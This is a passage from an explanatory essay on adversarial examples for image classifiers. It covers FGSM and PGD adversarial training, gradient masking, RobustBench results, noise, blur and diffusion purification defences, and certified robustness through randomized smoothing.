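Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. But the network changes with every update, so the adversarial examples soon go out of date and the program has to make new ones. At the speeds that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on a 2015 laptop, attacking all 60,000 MNIST training digits once would take over 33 hours with L-BFGS and ten minutes with FGSM, and training needs many such passes.

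With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could put the attack inside the training loop. For each image x with label y, they minimised the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on a fresh adversarial example:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x′, y),

where x′ is the FGSM example for x.

On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network's error fell from 1.14% with ordinary training to an average of 0.78% over five runs. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

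The network had not trained on these test digits. If its errors had lain in accidental pockets, correcting them near the training digits should have done little to prevent errors near new digits.

As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network on images with random noise under the same ℓ∞ limit. The error on FGSM examples was 86.2% when they moved every pixel up or down by 0.25 at random, and 90.4% when they drew each change uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. Random changes barely shift the score, and half the time they shift it in the harmless direction, so the training almost never includes a hard case. Noise would also miss thin pockets, so the control doesn't help to decide between pockets and broad regions.

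### Why one step was not enough

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training to ImageNet. Their networks resisted one-step attacks such as FGSM, and some did better on adversarial images than on clean ones. The higher accuracy was a bad sign, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation itself. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking.

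Networks trained on adversarial examples made in one step did not resist attacks that took several steps. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that this training did not improve resistance to such attacks on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that the networks also remained vulnerable to simple attacks.

FGSM uses the gradient only at the original image, so training can defeat it by changing the loss there without moving the decision boundary. For example, the loss might fall slightly over the first 0.01 in a harmful direction and then rise steeply. The gradient at the image then points away from that direction, but an attack that takes a small step and recalculates the gradient can still find the rise. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that it accounted for most of the robustness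 from one-step training.

In the 2014 results, examples made on the original maxout network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the trained network itself fooled it 17.9% of the time. An attacker using the network's own gradient should do better than one using another network's, so the trained network's gradient had probably become a poorer guide to finding adversarial examples.

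Training on multi-step attacks replaced the one-step method. Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error, which one can write as

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

FGSM estimates the inner maximum with one step. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues used PGD, which takes several, and trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that withstood multi-step attacks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes using 53 machines, each with one graphics processor, to train this way on ImageNet. Stalder and colleagues estimate that adversarial training usually takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Running the L-BFGS attack on every image would take far more.

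### Robust accuracy in 2026

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by the share of test images they still classify correctly under AutoAttack, and lowers the figure when someone finds a more effective attack. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it gives these results:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
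| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The highest-ranked network dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first. Attacks within the budget fool it on about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%.

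Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark above, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.5 points. These averages are approximate, because about half of the comparisons across all benchmarks used a related design when no figure existed for the exact one. The fragile-features account predicts a loss of this kind, but the comparison does not identify the cause.

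### Noise, blur and denoising

If adversarial examples lie in thin pockets, the natural remedy is to disturb the input slightly before classifying it, or to average the network's outputs over several disturbed copies. Gu and Rigazio tried both in 2014, averaging over 20 noisy runs. On a convolutional MNIST network, adding noise to the input and hidden layers restored the correct label for a little over 35% of the adversarial digits. Blurring worked better, and the strongest blur reduced the error on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8%, but it raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

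Gu and Rigazio took the weak effect of noise as a sign of large blind spots. But their attack used a single setting for all digits, chosen so that at least 99% of the attacks succeeded. Many of the examples therefore probably lay well past the boundary, where noise was less likely to move them back across it. This overshoot doesn't support the idea of small pockets, because it would have carried the examples out of them.

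Gu and Rigazio then trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. Adversarial digits that had fooled a network nearly every time now produced an error of 2.2% to 2.7% when the autoencoder had trained on examples made for the same network, and at most 9.2% when it had trained on examples made for another. But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, and an attacker can compute its gradient from end to end. When they attacked the combination, they needed an average distortion of 0.038 to 0.051, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone, so the new adversarial examples were closer to the original digits.

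Gu and Rigazio concluded that a defence should increase the smallest distortion that fools the whole system. During training, they penalised layers whose output changed sharply with their input. The distortion needed to fool the system rose to between 0.102 and 0.107, a small improvement, and the error on clean digits rose slightly in most cases.

More recently, Stalder and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges. By their analysis, noise works against thin filaments of errors but not large clusters, and a filter works only against errors far from the image. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 0.2% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. Noise raised this to 25.5%, and noise followed by the filter raised it to 36.5%. Accuracy with both was 18.9% against an attack that averages its gradient over many random draws.

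Stalder and colleagues infer from the pattern of gains that filaments are always present to some degree and that some are "rather thick", but they call these observations qualitative and untested. The gains may have a simpler explanation, since they used the noise in training as well as in testing, and training a network to classify noisy images correctly can move even a flat boundary further away from the images.

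With the same preprocessing added to adversarial training, accuracy reached 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under the version of the attack that allows for randomness. This roughly matches the top of the leaderboard. Training takes less computation, but clean accuracy is only 90.12%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent, although some of the gain remained under an attack they designed to get around this.

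### A guarantee from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned averaging over noise into a defence with a proof. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a base network on each copy and outputs the most common label. If the correct label has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

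R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, for instance, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary, but here it gives a guarantee for errors of any shape. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Before the shift, 1% of the cloud consists of errors. The shift helps the attacker most if all these errors lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary must be 0.58 from the centre of the cloud. Any other arrangement of the same 1%, including scattered pockets, helps the attacker less. Even in the worst case, errors become the majority only once the centre of the cloud has crossed the boundary, which takes a shift of more than 0.58.

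On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 using one classifier, and for 12% within a radius of 3 using another. Spread evenly over all pixel values, these radii amount to changes of about a third of a grey level and two grey levels respectively. The first classifier was 67% accurate on clean photographs and the second 44%. Since nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

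A majority vote can overrule rare errors, but this success does not show that adversarial examples lie in thin pockets. Smoothing would correct Tanay and Griffin's toy classifier, which is wrong on every rational number. Any number plus Gaussian noise is irrational with probability 1, so the vote would give the right sign for every number except zero. But Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing changes none of the answers of a two-class linear classifier.

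The ImageNet results cannot show which case is closer to real networks. Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs might not recognise them. As with the preprocessing of Stalder and colleagues, this training could have moved a broad region of errors farther from the images, and the vote could have cancelled the effect of small pockets. Their comparison with an undefended network changes both the training and the voting, so it doesn't separate the two effects. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the base network's errors.

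### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In diffusion-based purification, a program adds some noise to an image, has the model remove it, and passes the result to a classifier. The usual explanation was that this brings an adversarial image back towards the clean original.

Liu and Wei, however, found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images with a standard diffusion model moved them further from the clean ones, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the purified images also looked less like the originals than the attacked images did.

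Much of the apparent robustness came from randomness in the purifier. The purifier draws new random numbers on every run, and these affect the purified image far more than the adversarial perturbation does. An attacker therefore computes a perturbation against one version of the system and tests it against another. When Liu and Wei used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a different attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

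Their cap model explains why. Perturbations computed for two different random draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, so a perturbation in the cap of errors for one draw is usually outside the cap for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws raised the similarity with the best perturbation for a given draw to only 0.17 and reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 59.3%.

The 23.7% figure shows that, for a given draw of random numbers, most images have an adversarial example within the budget. It does not predict a deployed system's accuracy, because an attacker cannot normally choose the random numbers the system will use. According to Liu and Wei, the remaining robustness is real and comes from compression. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier shrank the average radius of a cloud of nearby images from 1.00 to 0.24, so a small perturbation was usually much smaller when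 it reached the classifier.

### Gradient masking and failed searches

A network that masks its gradient can still be fooled by adversarial examples made using another network's gradient. In the MNIST measurements by Tramèr and colleagues, adversarial training had moved the decision boundary so little that a step long enough to overshoot an undefended network's boundary typically crossed the defended network's boundary too.

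Masking can also come from a processing step in front of the network. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels. The rounded value stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has no direction to follow. The classifier behind it may be as easy to fool as before. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced an attack that runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces such a step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For purifiers and other steps that return something close to their input, the approximation can leave the image unchanged. Against defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws, a method that later only partly worked on diffusion models. Cohen and colleagues cite this work among the attacks that broke many earlier defences and encouraged the search for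 provable ones.

Even a standardised test can miss some masking. RobustBench lists a defence that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% when it was also tested on adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. Another defence, which modifies the highest-ranked network after training, scored 75.28%, but its score fell to 73.10% when attackers approximated the modification in the backward pass. Bunzel's comparison uses the AutoAttack scores and so still ranks this second defence as the most robust.

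Random noise failed to find adversarial examples in 2013 because it seldom points towards the decision boundary, and gradient attacks fail on masked networks because the gradient no longer points towards it. Neither failure shows that the errors are absent, or even that they are far from the input. Early failures to find adversarial inputs for language models also turned out to be poor evidence that none existed.

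A failed search for adversarial examples is stronger evidence of robustness when a proof accompanies it. One small network on RobustBench was trained so that a program could verify its answers, and the proof covers 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The network still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so whether an adversarial example exists is unknown for only one image in 250. However, training it this way reduced its clean accuracy to 44.73%. RobustBench lists no such proof for the highest-ranked network, whose 73.71% is the share of images on which every attack so far has failed.
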